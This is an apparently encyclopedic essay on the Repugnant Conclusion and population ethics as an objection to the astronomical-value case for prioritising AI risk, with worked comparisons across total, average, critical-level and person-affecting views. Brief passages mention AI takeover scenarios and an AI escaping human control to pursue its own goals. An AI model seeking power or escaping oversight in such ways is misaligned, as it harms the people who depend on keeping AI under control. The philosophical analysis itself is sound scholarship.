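# The Repugnant Conclusion as an objection to the astronomical-value case for prioritising AI risk

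## What are the Repugnant Conclusion and the astronomical-value argument?

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist, how many people will exist and how well their lives will go. Philosophers who work on it look for a population axiology, a theory that ranks outcomes as better or worse even when they differ in who exists and how many people exist. The simplest is the total view, on which one population is better than another if it contains more total welfare, counting everyone who ever lives.

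In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that the total view implies that some vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a population of ten billion or more people with very good lives. He named this implication the Repugnant Conclusion. Later philosophers have also added up the value of lives to argue that reducing existential risk (a risk of annihilating Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtailing its potential) has enormous expected value, because the future could contain an enormous number of good lives. Many people who accept this astronomical-value argument think that the risks from artificial intelligence should come first among the world's problems. Critics reply that anyone who finds the Repugnant Conclusion unacceptable cannot consistently add up value in the way the argument requires.

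### The total view

A sum of welfare needs a zero point. On the total view, zero is the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Lives above zero are worth living and add to the total, and lives below zero subtract from it. With N people and an average welfare of Q, the value of a population is simply

Value = N × Q

The article *Population Ethics*, part of an online introduction to utilitarianism, gives an example in which 100 people at welfare 10 and 200 people at welfare 5 both have a total welfare of 1,000, so the two worlds are equally good. It follows that one can improve the world either by making existing people's lives better or by adding people whose lives are worth living. A happy child makes the world better just by living happily, apart from any joy the child brings to the parents. This does not mean that people should have as many children as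 possible, since on a crowded planet an extra person may reduce everyone else's total welfare by more than that person gains.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, Parfit came to the total view through cases about parents. A pregnant woman has an illness that will leave her child with a lasting disability unless she takes a simple treatment. Clearly she should take it, because her child will have a better life. A second woman, who is not yet pregnant, has an illness that will give her child the disability if she conceives now but not if she waits a few months. Most people think she should wait. But waiting is not better for her child, because a later conception involves a different egg and sperm and so produces a different child. Parfit thought that this change of identity should make no difference to the answer. The total view gets that result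 in a straightforward way, by adding up whatever makes life worth living, no matter whose life it is in.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit first stated the Repugnant Conclusion in his book *Reasons and Persons*, in a passage that Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) quote in *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* However good the lives of ten billion or more people may be, we can imagine a far bigger population that would be better, if nothing else differs, even though its members have "lives that are barely worth living".

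Take population A, with ten billion people at welfare 100, and population Z, with two trillion people at welfare 1. The units are arbitrary.

- A: 10^10 people × 100 = 10^12
- Z: 2 × 10^12 people × 1 = 2 × 10^12

Z has twice A's total welfare, so Z is better on the total view. Any population of more than one trillion people at welfare 1 would also beat A. At welfare 0.01, it would take more than 100 trillion people. In general, a population at welfare w beats A once it has more than 10^12 ÷ w members, so a large enough population can beat A at any welfare level above zero, however low.

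Parfit (2004), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, reprinted from 1986, compared Z to a vast heap of milk bottles with one drop in each, which might hold more milk than any other collection of bottles. He imagined the lives in Z as painless but drab, with nothing but "muzak and potatoes" (muzak is piped background music). Parfit granted that the world's limited resources would never let us produce Z, but he still thought it a fair test of a moral principle because we can imagine one such life and can imagine there being very many of them.

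Parfit found the result hard to accept, and he believed that most people would judge Z to be much worse than A. He therefore looked for a theory, which he called theory X, that would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and still give the right answer about the second mother, without other unacceptable implications. In 1984 he wrote that he had not found it. He was still working on the problem in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Parfit, 2016), where he defended a rival to the total view.

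Four of those rivals matter for the dispute about existential risk. On the average view, one population is better than another if its average welfare per life is higher, so A (average 100) is far better than Z (average 1). A critical-level view subtracts a fixed positive level from each life's welfare and adds up the results, so lives below that level make an outcome worse. With the level at 5, A scores 9.5 × 10^11 and Z scores minus 8 × 10^12. In 2016 Parfit defended a lexical view, on which enough very good lives are better than any number of lives barely worth living. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so failing to create a happy person does not make an outcome worse.

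### Bostrom's estimate of the lives at stake

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, put numbers on the astronomical-value argument. He started from the idea that stars are already burning through energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives. He then estimated how many potential lives are lost for every century that humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own.

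His main estimate assumes that future people could be minds running on computers. He bases it on the number of stars, the computing power a civilisation could get from each star with a planet-sized machine, and the processing power of a human brain.

- 10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second per star = 10^55 operations per second
- 10^55 ÷ 10^17 operations per second per brain = 10^38 human minds at a time

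If each of those minds lives for about a century, a century of delay means about 10^38 fewer lives. A century has roughly 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss per second is around 3 × 10^28, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

Nobody has built such a machine, and Bostrom relied on designs that other writers had sketched. The estimate also assumes that a simulated brain would have experiences. For readers who reject that assumption, Bostrom offered a second estimate that counts only biological humans. If an average star could sustain 10^10 people, the supercluster could hold 10^23, and every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10^15, but Bostrom argued that only the hugeness of the numbers matters, and 10^23 people is still more than ten trillion times the present population of the Earth.

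Bostrom also had to assume that the future lives would be worth living. He called this a weak assumption, since people commonly suppose that even present lives usually are, and a civilisation able to settle galaxies could presumably provide the minimum conditions for a worthwhile life. On the total view, this minimum is enough to give the future astronomical value. If all 10^23 biological humans had welfare 1, the level of population Z, their total welfare would be 10^23, a hundred billion times the total in population A. Bostrom did not predict a future of muzak and potatoes, and people who make the astronomical-value argument usually expect far better lives than that. But the total would be astronomical even if those lives were barely worth living, which is why the Repugnant Conclusion looks like a problem for them.

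### Why safety outranks speed

Bostrom argues from these figures that preventing an existential catastrophe matters more than speeding up technology. If settling the supercluster one second sooner adds at least 10^13 lives, then speeding up technology even slightly does more good than almost anything else a philanthropist could do. But a delay loses only the lives that people would have lived during it, whereas an existential catastrophe loses all future lives.

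He estimated that one percentage point less existential risk is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He did not print the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a settled civilisation would produce value v every year for T years, and that humanity has a probability p of getting that far. The expected value (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability) is p × v × T. Now suppose we could raise p by 0.01 at the price of starting d years later. The expected value becomes

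(p + 0.01) × v × (T − d)

The trade breaks even when d = 0.01 × T ÷ (p + 0.01). Since p + 0.01 is a probability and cannot exceed 1, d is always at least 1% of T. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of one billion years is 10 million years. The delays that anyone today could realistically cause last only years or decades, so the gain in safety far outweighs the loss from delay.

The value per year, v, drops out of this calculation. As long as v is positive, the comparison between safety and speed comes out the same whether the supercluster would hold 10^38 people or 10^23, and however happy they would be. The huge numbers are needed to compare reducing existential risk with doing some other kind of good, such as preventing malaria.

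Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for "standard utilitarians", who want the greatest total well-being and count lives that might never begin. He thought many non-utilitarians should agree, but that utilitarians with a person-affecting view would have to balance safety against speed.

### From existential risk to AI

*Astronomical Waste* does not single out any particular danger. The case for prioritising AI also needs a claim about which existential risks are large and which of them people can reduce.

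The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours came to prioritise AI risk in stages. Its article *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* describes how the group started with global poverty, then moved on to factory farming and then to future generations. The article compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse if only the present generation counts, but far worse if future generations count too, because they would never exist. This reasoning led the group to existential risks. It now ranks the risks from advanced AI, including loss of human control over autonomous systems and the use of AI to concentrate power, highest among the world's problems.

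This view is common among longtermists, who hold that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Thorstad (2026) observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that many longtermists, when pressed to name existential risks, call AI the leading one this century.

In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate the value of reducing extinction risk. They give future populations of between 10^14 and 10^45 for scenarios ranging from an Earthbound humanity to digital minds across the Milky Way. Their main estimate of the expected number is 10^24, and they repeat every calculation with 10^18 and 10^14 for readers who are sceptical about space settlement and digital minds. Even with 10^14 future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives. They then ask how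 much good $100 would do, provisionally assuming that the total view is true, and use antimalarial bednets as the benchmark for doing good in the near term.

| Use of $100 | Lives gained if 10^24 are to come | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antimalarial bednets (near-term effect only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing extinction-level pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
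| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

AI comes out far ahead in every column, and in the last one it is the only long-term cause that beats bednets. It also has the weakest evidence. Asteroid detection has a track record and a known cost, while Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence on AI. Experts tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at between 1% and 10%. Greaves and MacAskill took 0.1% over the coming century as a highly conservative figure and guessed that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes, which would cut existential risk by 0.001 percentage points.

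The second guess depends on how little money the field had in 2021, when the only major foundation with a key focus on it was spending under $30 million a year. The field has more money now, and Thorstad counts government institutes in Britain and the United States among the organisations that have put significant resources into existential risk from AI. The next billion dollars may well achieve less than the first would have. Still, the AI figure would have to be 4,000 times too high for bednets to match it on the smallest estimate of the future, and 40 trillion times too high on the main one.

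An AI catastrophe also might not leave the universe empty. Greaves and MacAskill describe takeovers in which an AI, or a dictator using one, fills the galaxy with a large workforce, perhaps mostly digital. In those cases the loss comes from how badly the future goes, and the number of future beings may hardly change.

Thorstad himself disputes the empirical step, arguing that nobody has given good reason to expect a wide range of AI systems to seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. If he is right, the case for prioritising AI risk is weaker even for someone who accepts the total view and its Repugnant Conclusion.

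## How do critics use the Repugnant Conclusion, and does it refute the total view?

Critics of longtermism use the Repugnant Conclusion both indirectly and directly. The indirect objection goes after the theory behind the astronomical-value argument:

1. The astronomical-value argument needs the total view.
2. The total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion.
3. The Repugnant Conclusion is false.
4. So the total view is false, and the astronomical-value argument loses its support.

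The direct objection is that anyone who puts existential risk first for the sake of 10^23 possible people is already making a repugnant trade, because the money and attention could have gone to people who are alive and in need. This objection does not depend on which theory the argument uses. A longtermist who replaced the total view with another theory might escape the indirect objection, but would still face the direct one if the new theory recommended the same trade.

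### Present people against possible people

The philosopher Émile Torres (2021), in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, makes the objection directly by imagining a choice between two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other raises the probability that 10^14 future people will exist by one millionth of one percentage point. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures the two buttons are equally valuable, and Torres concludes that the two philosophers would have to flip a coin. In another of Torres's examples, a donor can either lift a billion people out of extreme poverty or benefit ten billion of the people who might one day live in the Virgo Supercluster. This example is less telling, because if the benefits are the same size, there is nothing strange about helping ten billion people instead of one billion, unless it matters that they live far in the future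 or may never exist.

Whether these trades are repugnant in Parfit's sense depends on how good the future lives would be. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom required only "minimally favorable conditions", which a future of lives barely worth living could meet. Torres reports that he wrote elsewhere of "rich and happy lives" inside computer simulations. If the happier description is right, these trades are not instances of the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who thinks A is better than Z can still think a galaxy full of people as happy as those in A would be better than A.

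Torres mainly objects to the idea that creating a life is worth as much as saving one. In *A Harmful Idea*, a later reply to a critic, Torres imagines a runaway trolley. If it stays on its track, it will hit nobody, but for complicated causal reasons five possible people will never be born. A bystander can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one actual person. Torres thinks that longtermist reasoning favours diverting the trolley, and that this is plainly wrong.

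Some longtermists agree with the judgement behind this case. *Total utilitarianism*, according to *saving lives vs creating lives*, wrongly makes paying for extra births an adequate substitute for antimalarial bednets. The essay's alternative gives us only weak reasons to create a new life and much stronger reasons to help someone who already exists. But enough weak reasons can still add up. Suppose creating a life counts for a thousandth as much as saving one. With 10^14 future people, Torres's second button is then worth only 1,000 saved lives, and the first button wins easily. With 10^18 future people it is worth ten million, and the second button wins. To block the trade at every population size, Torres needs new lives to count for nothing, or needs some limit on how far their value adds up. (The buttons also leave out the people alive today whom an existential catastrophe would kill.)

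Hyde (2023), in *The Problem with Longtermism*, calls longtermism an applied and worse version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Philosophers who compare A with Z assume that Z would come about, whereas longtermists, Hyde argues, would sacrifice present happiness for a mere chance of a larger future. On their reasoning, a 0.0001% chance of something that lasts a trillion years is worth as much as a certain million years. This worry is fair, but it is about gambling, and it would be just as pressing if every future life were splendid. Someone who holds the total view could share it, since ranking populations doesn't settle how to act when the odds are tiny.

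### The attack on the theory

The indirect objection has had more versions. In *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, Rupert Read and Émile Torres (2023) criticised MacAskill's statement in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that "more of a good thing is better". They imagine a world of 100 people, each with a happiness of 100, and two ways to improve it.

- At the start: 100 × 100 = 10,000
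- Double everyone's happiness: 100 × 200 = 20,000
- Add 20,000 people with a happiness of 1: 10,000 + 20,000 = 30,000

On the total view, we should add the 20,000 people. Read and Torres reply that most of us would immediately see that adding so many lives barely worth living would not make the world better.

That reply contains two judgements, first that doubling everyone's happiness is better than adding the new people, and second that adding them is no improvement at all. Only the first is needed to resist the total view here, and it is compatible with MacAskill's sentence, since more of a good thing can be better without being better than every alternative. The second is much stronger, because it gives no weight to 20,000 lives worth living, even when adding them makes nobody else worse off.

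The philosopher Kieran Setiya made a more careful version of the complaint in *The New Moral Mathematics*, published in the *Boston Review* in 2022. He considers a choice between saving a million lives today and cutting the probability of human extinction by 0.0001 percentage points. If eight trillion people are still to come, the cut is worth eight million lives in expectation, so a utilitarian should let the million die. Setiya accepts that people who reject utilitarianism can still care about strangers in the far future. He questions whether those strangers matter in the way MacAskill thinks, and argues that MacAskill's case rests on "contentious, counterintuitive claims" in population ethics.

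In *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023), the economist John Quiggin offers a replacement for the total view. He treats utilitarianism as a theory of how a political community should share its resources, giving each member equal weight. A child who is never born is not a member, so Quiggin thinks it makes no sense to give that child any weight. He concludes that we should aim for the highest average welfare, and he would welcome the world's population shrinking from billions to hundreds of millions if living standards rose as it did.

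A standard objection to the average view is that it implies one person with a slightly better life would be better than any number of people with very good lives. Quiggin answers that this could never happen, because humans are social animals and live badly alone, and that the theory is meant to guide real choices about population. But that defence is just as good for the total view, since Z could never come about either, as Parfit granted.

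In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Avital Balwit accused Torres of selective quotation for quoting Bostrom's "priority number one, two, three and four" without the words "for standard utilitarians". Balwit, who then worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, pointed out that Bostrom was deriving the implications of a theory he does not hold himself. Torres answered that the target was the view Bostrom had set out, regardless of who believes it, and that total utilitarianism largely motivates the argument of *Astronomical Waste*.

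Balwit is right about the quotation, and a reader of Torres's essay would get a false idea of what Bostrom had claimed. But the missing words, if anything, strengthen the indirect objection, because they make the priority of existential risk depend on a theory that a reader may reject.

### AIs as utility monsters

In September 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attacked the total view with a different case in *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay for the online publication AI Frontiers. He asks what would follow if AIs were sentient and could get far more pleasure than humans from the same amount of energy. Philosophers call a being that turns resources into welfare so efficiently a utility monster. On the total view, we should give it everything and leave nothing for ourselves. Hendrycks notes that Bostrom and Carl Shulman have discussed a compromise in which such AIs receive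 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. He worries that utilitarians who work at AI companies might accept some risk of human extinction to bring about a universe of blissful machines. Such a universe would hardly count as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, because the definition covers Earth-originating intelligent life in general.

This case differs from the Repugnant Conclusion because it doesn't trade quality of life for a larger population. The AIs have superb lives, and there need not be more of them than there were humans. If ten billion AIs at welfare 1,000 replaced ten billion humans at welfare 100, the average would rise tenfold along with the total. So the average view, which Quiggin adopts to escape the Repugnant Conclusion, favours the replacement too. Quiggin dismisses utility monsters because a trillionaire's loss matters less than the gains the money could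 bring a hundred other people. That is true of trillionaires, but a utility monster by definition keeps gaining more from each extra unit of resources than anyone else would.

A utilitarian can still favour human survival, because AIs might feel nothing or might suffer. An AI that escaped human control would pursue whatever goals it happened to have, and there is no particular reason to expect those goals to include happy minds of any kind. These are good reasons for a utilitarian to worry about AI risk today, but they depend on the facts. Hendrycks expects some utilitarians to gamble with human survival if the facts turn out to be different.

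### The mere addition argument

None of the critics disputes that the total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Their objection also requires the Repugnant Conclusion to be false, and the main obstacle is an argument that reaches it without assuming the total view. Parfit called his version of this argument the mere addition paradox. A shorter version uses only one population between A and Z.

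| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1.00 × 10^12 | 100 |
| A+ | The same 10 billion at 101, plus 1.99 trillion others at 0.4 | 1.81 × 10^12 | 0.90 |
| Z | The same 2 trillion people as in A+, all at 1 | 2.00 × 10^12 | 1 |

The argument has three steps.

1. A+ is better than A. Everyone in A gains, and the extra people have lives worth living and take nothing from anybody.
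2. Z is better than A+. It has the same people, with a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality.
3. If Z is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

The second step may look suspicious, since ten billion people fall from 101 to 1. Parfit's own version is more gradual. It starts with A and adds another ten billion people at 60 without affecting anyone else, which surely does not make things worse. All twenty billion people then move to 85, so half of them lose 15 each and the other half gain 25 each. The argument repeats these two changes, each time doubling the population and leaving everyone at 85% of the previous welfare level. After 29 rounds there are about 5 × 10^18 people, and their welfare is below 1.

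Avoiding the conclusion requires rejecting a step, and the rivals to the total view reject different ones. The average view rejects the first step because the average falls from 100 to 0.90. A critical-level view with the level at 5 also rejects it, because the score drops from 9.5 × 10^11 to minus 8.2 × 10^12. A lexical view rejects the second step because no number of small gains can make up for the loss of ten billion very good lives. A simple person-affecting view accepts the first two steps but still ranks A above Z, because everyone in A would be worse off in Z and the other people in Z would lose nothing by never existing. It therefore rejects the third step, and its rankings form a cycle.

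These moves have counterintuitive implications of their own. On the average view, if everyone alive is in agony at minus 100, creating more people in agony at minus 90 is an improvement. On the critical-level view, ten billion people at minus 100 score minus 1.05 × 10^12, which is better than Z's minus 8 × 10^12, so a world of torment ranks above a world of lives barely worth living. Many people would find that harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion.

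### What an impossibility theorem proves

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng and the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius have turned reasoning of this sort into impossibility theorems. Such a theorem starts with conditions that each look hard to deny, for example that it is better if everyone is better off, or that we should avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. It proves that no population axiology can satisfy them all. Any theory that Parfit failed to find must therefore break at least one of the conditions.

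But the theorem does not settle whether we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion or reject one of the other conditions. MacAskill calls the premises that lead to the Repugnant Conclusion "close to indisputable" and takes this as a reason to accept it. Hyde objects that the paradox is a problem precisely because the premises are plausible.

If the three steps above are all true, then so is the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who is 95% sure that the Repugnant Conclusion is false must therefore have doubts about the three steps that add up to at least 95%, or nearly a third for each step if the doubts are spread evenly. Someone with only a 1% doubt about each step should be at least 97% sure that the Repugnant Conclusion is true. Hyde is entitled to start from confidence that the conclusion is false, and MacAskill from confidence in the steps, but nobody can consistently find every step obvious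 and the conclusion absurd.

Longtermism's critics face impossibility results too. In *How to neglect the long term*, Hayden Wilkinson considers people who would reject longtermism on moral grounds alone, even if we had promising ways to benefit vast numbers of future people. He proves that their position must have severe theoretical problems, and suspects that these are worse than the problems with accepting longtermism. He thinks critics would do better to argue about the facts.

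### The 2021 statement

In 2021 Zuber and colleagues, a group of 29 philosophers and economists, agreed that a theory may be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of population ethics. Their reasons differed. Some accept the conclusion. Some are undecided but would not be much troubled if it turned out to be true, or would weigh it against other considerations. Others argue that the idea is senseless.

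One complaint about the statement is that it works as a petition. Twenty-nine signatures are not an argument that Z is better than A, and the signatories could not have offered a shared argument for that because they disagree about whether it is true. They also included well-known longtermists, such as Greaves, MacAskill, Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead, who had an interest in the outcome. Still, they signed a claim about how to do research, and their collective judgement on that is worth something. If people with such different views of the Repugnant Conclusion all think it should not disqualify a theory, a critic has to do more than cite it. The New Statesman (2022), for instance, presented MacAskill's support for the Repugnant Conclusion as a troubling result of his utilitarianism, as if the name were enough to show that it was.

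Balwit similarly argues against Torres that every view in population ethics has highly counterintuitive implications, so if one such implication were enough to refute a view, no view would be correct. She adds that the total view does not seem any worse off than its rivals.

Her first point is sound, but the second needs a separate argument. A problem that rival theories share is still a problem, and some theories can have much worse problems than others. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who has written critically about longtermism, rejects the claim that every position in population ethics has serious problems. He thinks philosophers published largely correct answers long ago. Even someone who disagrees with him has to compare the theories' implications one by one, and people who do so reach different conclusions.

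The impossibility theorems are also a problem for the total view's defenders, because if every population axiology must break some condition that looks hard to deny, we should be less confident in all of them. A person might reasonably give the total view a 30% chance of being right, and the rest to its rivals. This does not refute the total view. But Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of what $100 can do provisionally assume it, so such a person cannot work out what they should do from those estimates without also knowing what the other theories imply about the future.

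## Does astronomical value disappear on theories that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?

Some theories that could replace the total view avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and still make extinction an astronomical loss. A theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by limiting how much lives barely worth living can add to a population's value. Extinction is an astronomical loss on any theory that lets the value of good future lives keep adding up as their number grows, and a theory can easily do this while also setting that limit.

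The table covers the five theories introduced earlier and the capped view, a compromise between the total and average views. On a capped view, each extra person with a good life makes the world better, but by less than the one before, and the value levels off as the population grows. Some answers depend on the background population, meaning all the individuals whose existence and welfare a choice does not affect, such as past people and animals.

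| Theory | Does it imply the Repugnant Conclusion? | Does preventing extinction have astronomical value? |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Yes | Yes, if future lives are worth living on average |
| Critical-level view | No | Yes, if future lives average above the critical level; below it, preventing extinction is astronomically bad |
| Lexical view | No | Yes, if enough future people have very good lives |
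| Average view | No | Only with a large background population, and only if future lives are better than the background average |
| Capped view | No | Up to the cap; with a large background population, as on the average view |
| Person-affecting view | No | No, because people who never exist lose nothing |

### A worked example

Suppose an act cuts the probability of extinction by one in a million, and that 10^15 people with a welfare of 80 will live if humanity survives. A rival act gives a million living people 50 extra units of welfare each. On the total view:

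- Rival act: 10^6 × 50 = 5 × 10^7
- Risk cut: 10^-6 × 10^15 × 80 = 8 × 10^10

The risk cut is worth 1,600 times as much as the alternative. A critical-level view, which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, subtracts 10 from the value of each future life if the critical level is 10. That reduces the value of the risk cut by one eighth, to 7 × 10^10, which is still 1,400 times the value of the alternative.

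The lexical view that Parfit defended in 2016 agrees with the total view here if it counts lives at welfare 80 as very good and adds up their value. Parfit had to explain how no number of lesser lives could outweigh very good ones, since a series of small steps leads from welfare 80 down to welfare 1. He answered that comparisons between such populations are imprecise, so neither of two populations may be better than the other even though they are not exactly equal in value. A larger population at 79 might then be no worse than a smaller one at 80, and a still larger one at 78 no worse than the one at 79, but it would not follow that Z is no worse than A. None of this makes extinction less bad, because Parfit wanted to stop mediocre lives from outweighing very good ones, and extinction would prevent 10^15 very good ones.

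The average view gives a different result. Suppose there are 10^11 other lives, roughly the number of humans who have ever lived, with an average welfare of 30, and humanity has a 90% chance of survival. The average over all of history stays at 30 if humanity dies out and rises to almost 80 if it survives.

- Risk cut: 10^-6 × 50 = 5 × 10^-5
- Rival act, if humanity dies out: 0.1 × (5 × 10^7 ÷ 10^11) = 5 × 10^-5
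- Rival act, if humanity survives: 0.9 × (5 × 10^7 ÷ 10^15) = 4.5 × 10^-8

The two acts have roughly equal value. Nearly all of the rival's value comes from the 10% chance of extinction, because a benefit to a million people changes the average noticeably only if few people ever live. If the chance of extinction were 1%, the risk cut would be about 10 times as valuable as the rival, and if it were 50%, the rival would be 5 times as valuable as the risk cut.

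On a capped view, the result depends on where value levels off. One simple version multiplies average welfare by n × K ÷ (n + K), where n is the number of people and K sets the cap. If K is a trillion, reducing the risk is about 17 times as valuable as the alternative.

On a person-affecting view that counts only the eight billion people alive today, if each has 40 units of welfare at stake, the risk cut is worth 10^-6 × 8 × 10^9 × 40 = 3.2 × 10^5. The rival is worth more than 150 times as much.

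Now suppose that future people would have a welfare of only 5.

| Theory | Rival act | Risk cut, future welfare 80 | Risk cut, future welfare 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 5 × 10^7 | 8 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^9 |
| Critical-level (level 10) | 5 × 10^7 | 7 × 10^10 | minus 5 × 10^9 |
| Average | 5 × 10^-5 | 5 × 10^-5 | minus 2.5 × 10^-5 |
| Capped (K at a trillion) | 4.6 × 10^6 | 7.7 × 10^7 | 2.3 × 10^6 |
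| Person-affecting | 5 × 10^7 | 3.2 × 10^5 | 3.2 × 10^5 |

On the total view, the risk cut is still better by 100 to 1. People who reject the Repugnant Conclusion object to this kind of trade. On the critical-level view, preventing extinction is instead an astronomical harm. A lexical view also stops supporting the risk cut if enough very good lives depend on the alternative, since no number of lives at 5 could outweigh them. So the quality of future lives matters far more on both of these views than on the total view, where any life above zero adds value.

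The critical-level view's answer has the drawback described earlier, which is that the view can rank many mildly good lives below a smaller number of lives in torment.

### Large background populations

The near tie on the average view came from counting only 10^11 other lives. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, proved that the average view, capped views and several egalitarian theories behave more and more like additive ones as the background population grows. For the average view the proof is short. Suppose Z background individuals have an average welfare of c, and an option adds X individuals with an average welfare of w. The overall average rises by

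X × (w − c) ÷ (X + Z)

When Z is far larger than X, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the options rank by X × (w − c). This is the critical-level formula, with the background population's average welfare as the critical level.

In the worked example, replace the 10^11 other lives with 10^20, again at welfare 30.

- Risk cut: 10^-6 × 10^15 × 50 ÷ 10^20 = 5 × 10^-10
- Rival act: 5 × 10^7 ÷ 10^20 = 5 × 10^-13

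The average view now favours cutting the risk by about 1,000 to 1.

A background of 10^20 is realistic if animals count. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that about 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and about 5 × 10^20 vertebrates in the last 500 million years. Their estimate of the background is still equivalent to about 2 × 10^13 humans when they count only mammals and weight them by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so that a mouse counts for less than a person. With 10^13 background lives at 30, the average view favours the risk cut in our example by about 90 to 1.

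A defender of the average view could instead leave out everyone whom our actions cannot affect, including the dead. Tarsney and Thomas answer that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. It can also give conflicting aims to two people who accept the same theory and know the same facts, because people living at different times would leave out different individuals. These are good replies to the average view as a theory of how good the world is, but they have less force against Quiggin, who averages over the members of a political community and would presumably not include prehistoric animals.

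The result has two other limits. First, Tarsney and Thomas compare a world that suffers a catastrophe with one that avoids it, and don't settle how to choose under risk. The figure of 1,000 to 1 rests on the assumption that we should maximise the expected average, and they think people who hold non-additive theories have good reasons to look for a different rule. Second, a large background makes extinction matter a great deal, but whether extinction is bad depends on the background's average welfare. If the background consists mostly of small animals with short lives, that average is probably close to zero, and the average view will agree closely with the total view. If it consists mostly of flourishing alien civilisations at welfare 90, then 10^15 human lives at 80 would lower the average, and preventing our extinction would be a serious harm.

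Background populations also lead the average view to conclusions very like the one it was supposed to avoid. Suppose there are 10^20 small animals at welfare 0, and we can add either population A (ten billion people at 100) or population Z (two trillion people at 1). Adding A raises the average by 10^-8 and adding Z raises it by twice as much, so adding Z is better. If the animals are instead at minus 2, adding even two trillion people at minus 1, whose lives are worse than nothing, would be better than adding A, which is a worse conclusion than any the total view implies.

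Spears and Budolfson (2021) generalised the point in *Repugnant conclusions*. Philosophers had usually defined the Repugnant Conclusion to exclude cases with an unaffected population. Spears and Budolfson argue that this exclusion is morally irrelevant, and prove that without it every plausible way of ranking populations implies some repugnant conclusion. They infer that the Repugnant Conclusion cannot help us choose between theories. A critic can question what they count as plausible, or insist that a whole world of drab lives is worse than the same lives added to a universe full of animals. But it is hard to see why the existence of animals long ago should make it acceptable to choose Z over A today.

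Spears and Stefánsson, in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, reach a similar result for two leading capped views. If such a view accepts even a very weak version of the claim that adding good lives does not make things worse, then it is almost identical to the total view under plausible assumptions about how many individuals ever live and how well they live. Adopting such a view only to escape the Repugnant Conclusion would therefore achieve very little.

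### Theories that add up only part of what matters

Bostrom argued in 2003 that the astronomical-value argument doesn't need a fully additive theory, only one on which some significant component of the good is additive. A theory might also value diversity, for instance, and hold that each additional person adds less of it. In the worked example, if only 1% of the value of future lives is additive and the rest counts for nothing, the reduction in risk is worth 8 × 10^8, or 16 times the value of the rival act. The rival act is better only if the additive part is less than 1/1,600 of the value of future lives. This is a strong reply to people who think numbers matter less than the total view implies, but it doesn't work against a person-affecting view, on which the additive part is zero.

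Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case for preventing extinction may depend on controversial claims in population ethics. Their argument that longtermism is robust relies instead on the AI takeovers described earlier, which would change how well future lives go but might hardly change how many there are. Suppose humanity is certain to survive, and an act has a one-in-a-million chance of raising the welfare of each of 10^15 future people from 20 to 80. On the total view this is worth 6 × 10^10, or 1,200 times the rival act. The critical-level view gives the same ratio because the critical level cancels out. The average view also gives this ratio, because it divides the value of both acts by the same number of people.

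The agreement is less complete if humanity might die out. With the earlier 10% chance of extinction and only 10^11 other lives, the act scores 6 × 10^-5 on the average view and the rival scores 5 × 10^-5, nearly a tie again. Whether person-affecting views agree depends on how they treat future people whose identities depend on our choices.

### Acting when unsure which theory is right

Many people are unsure which of these theories is true. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) ask what such people should do if they treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. These people would multiply each option's value on each theory by their credence in that theory (how likely they think it is to be true), then add up the results. A theory then has more influence when more would be at stake if it were true.

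In one of Greaves and Ord's examples, people now alive can give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to cut the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. Humanity's expected future is a million years, with seven billion people per century. On the total view, the sacrifice loses the equivalent of seven million lives and gains the equivalent of 700 million. The net gain is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view, so someone should make the sacrifice if their credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in the person-affecting view. In the worked example, the corresponding figure is about 1 in 1,600. Greaves and Ord show that if the number of possible future people is large enough, any credence above zero in the total view is enough to justify the sacrifice.

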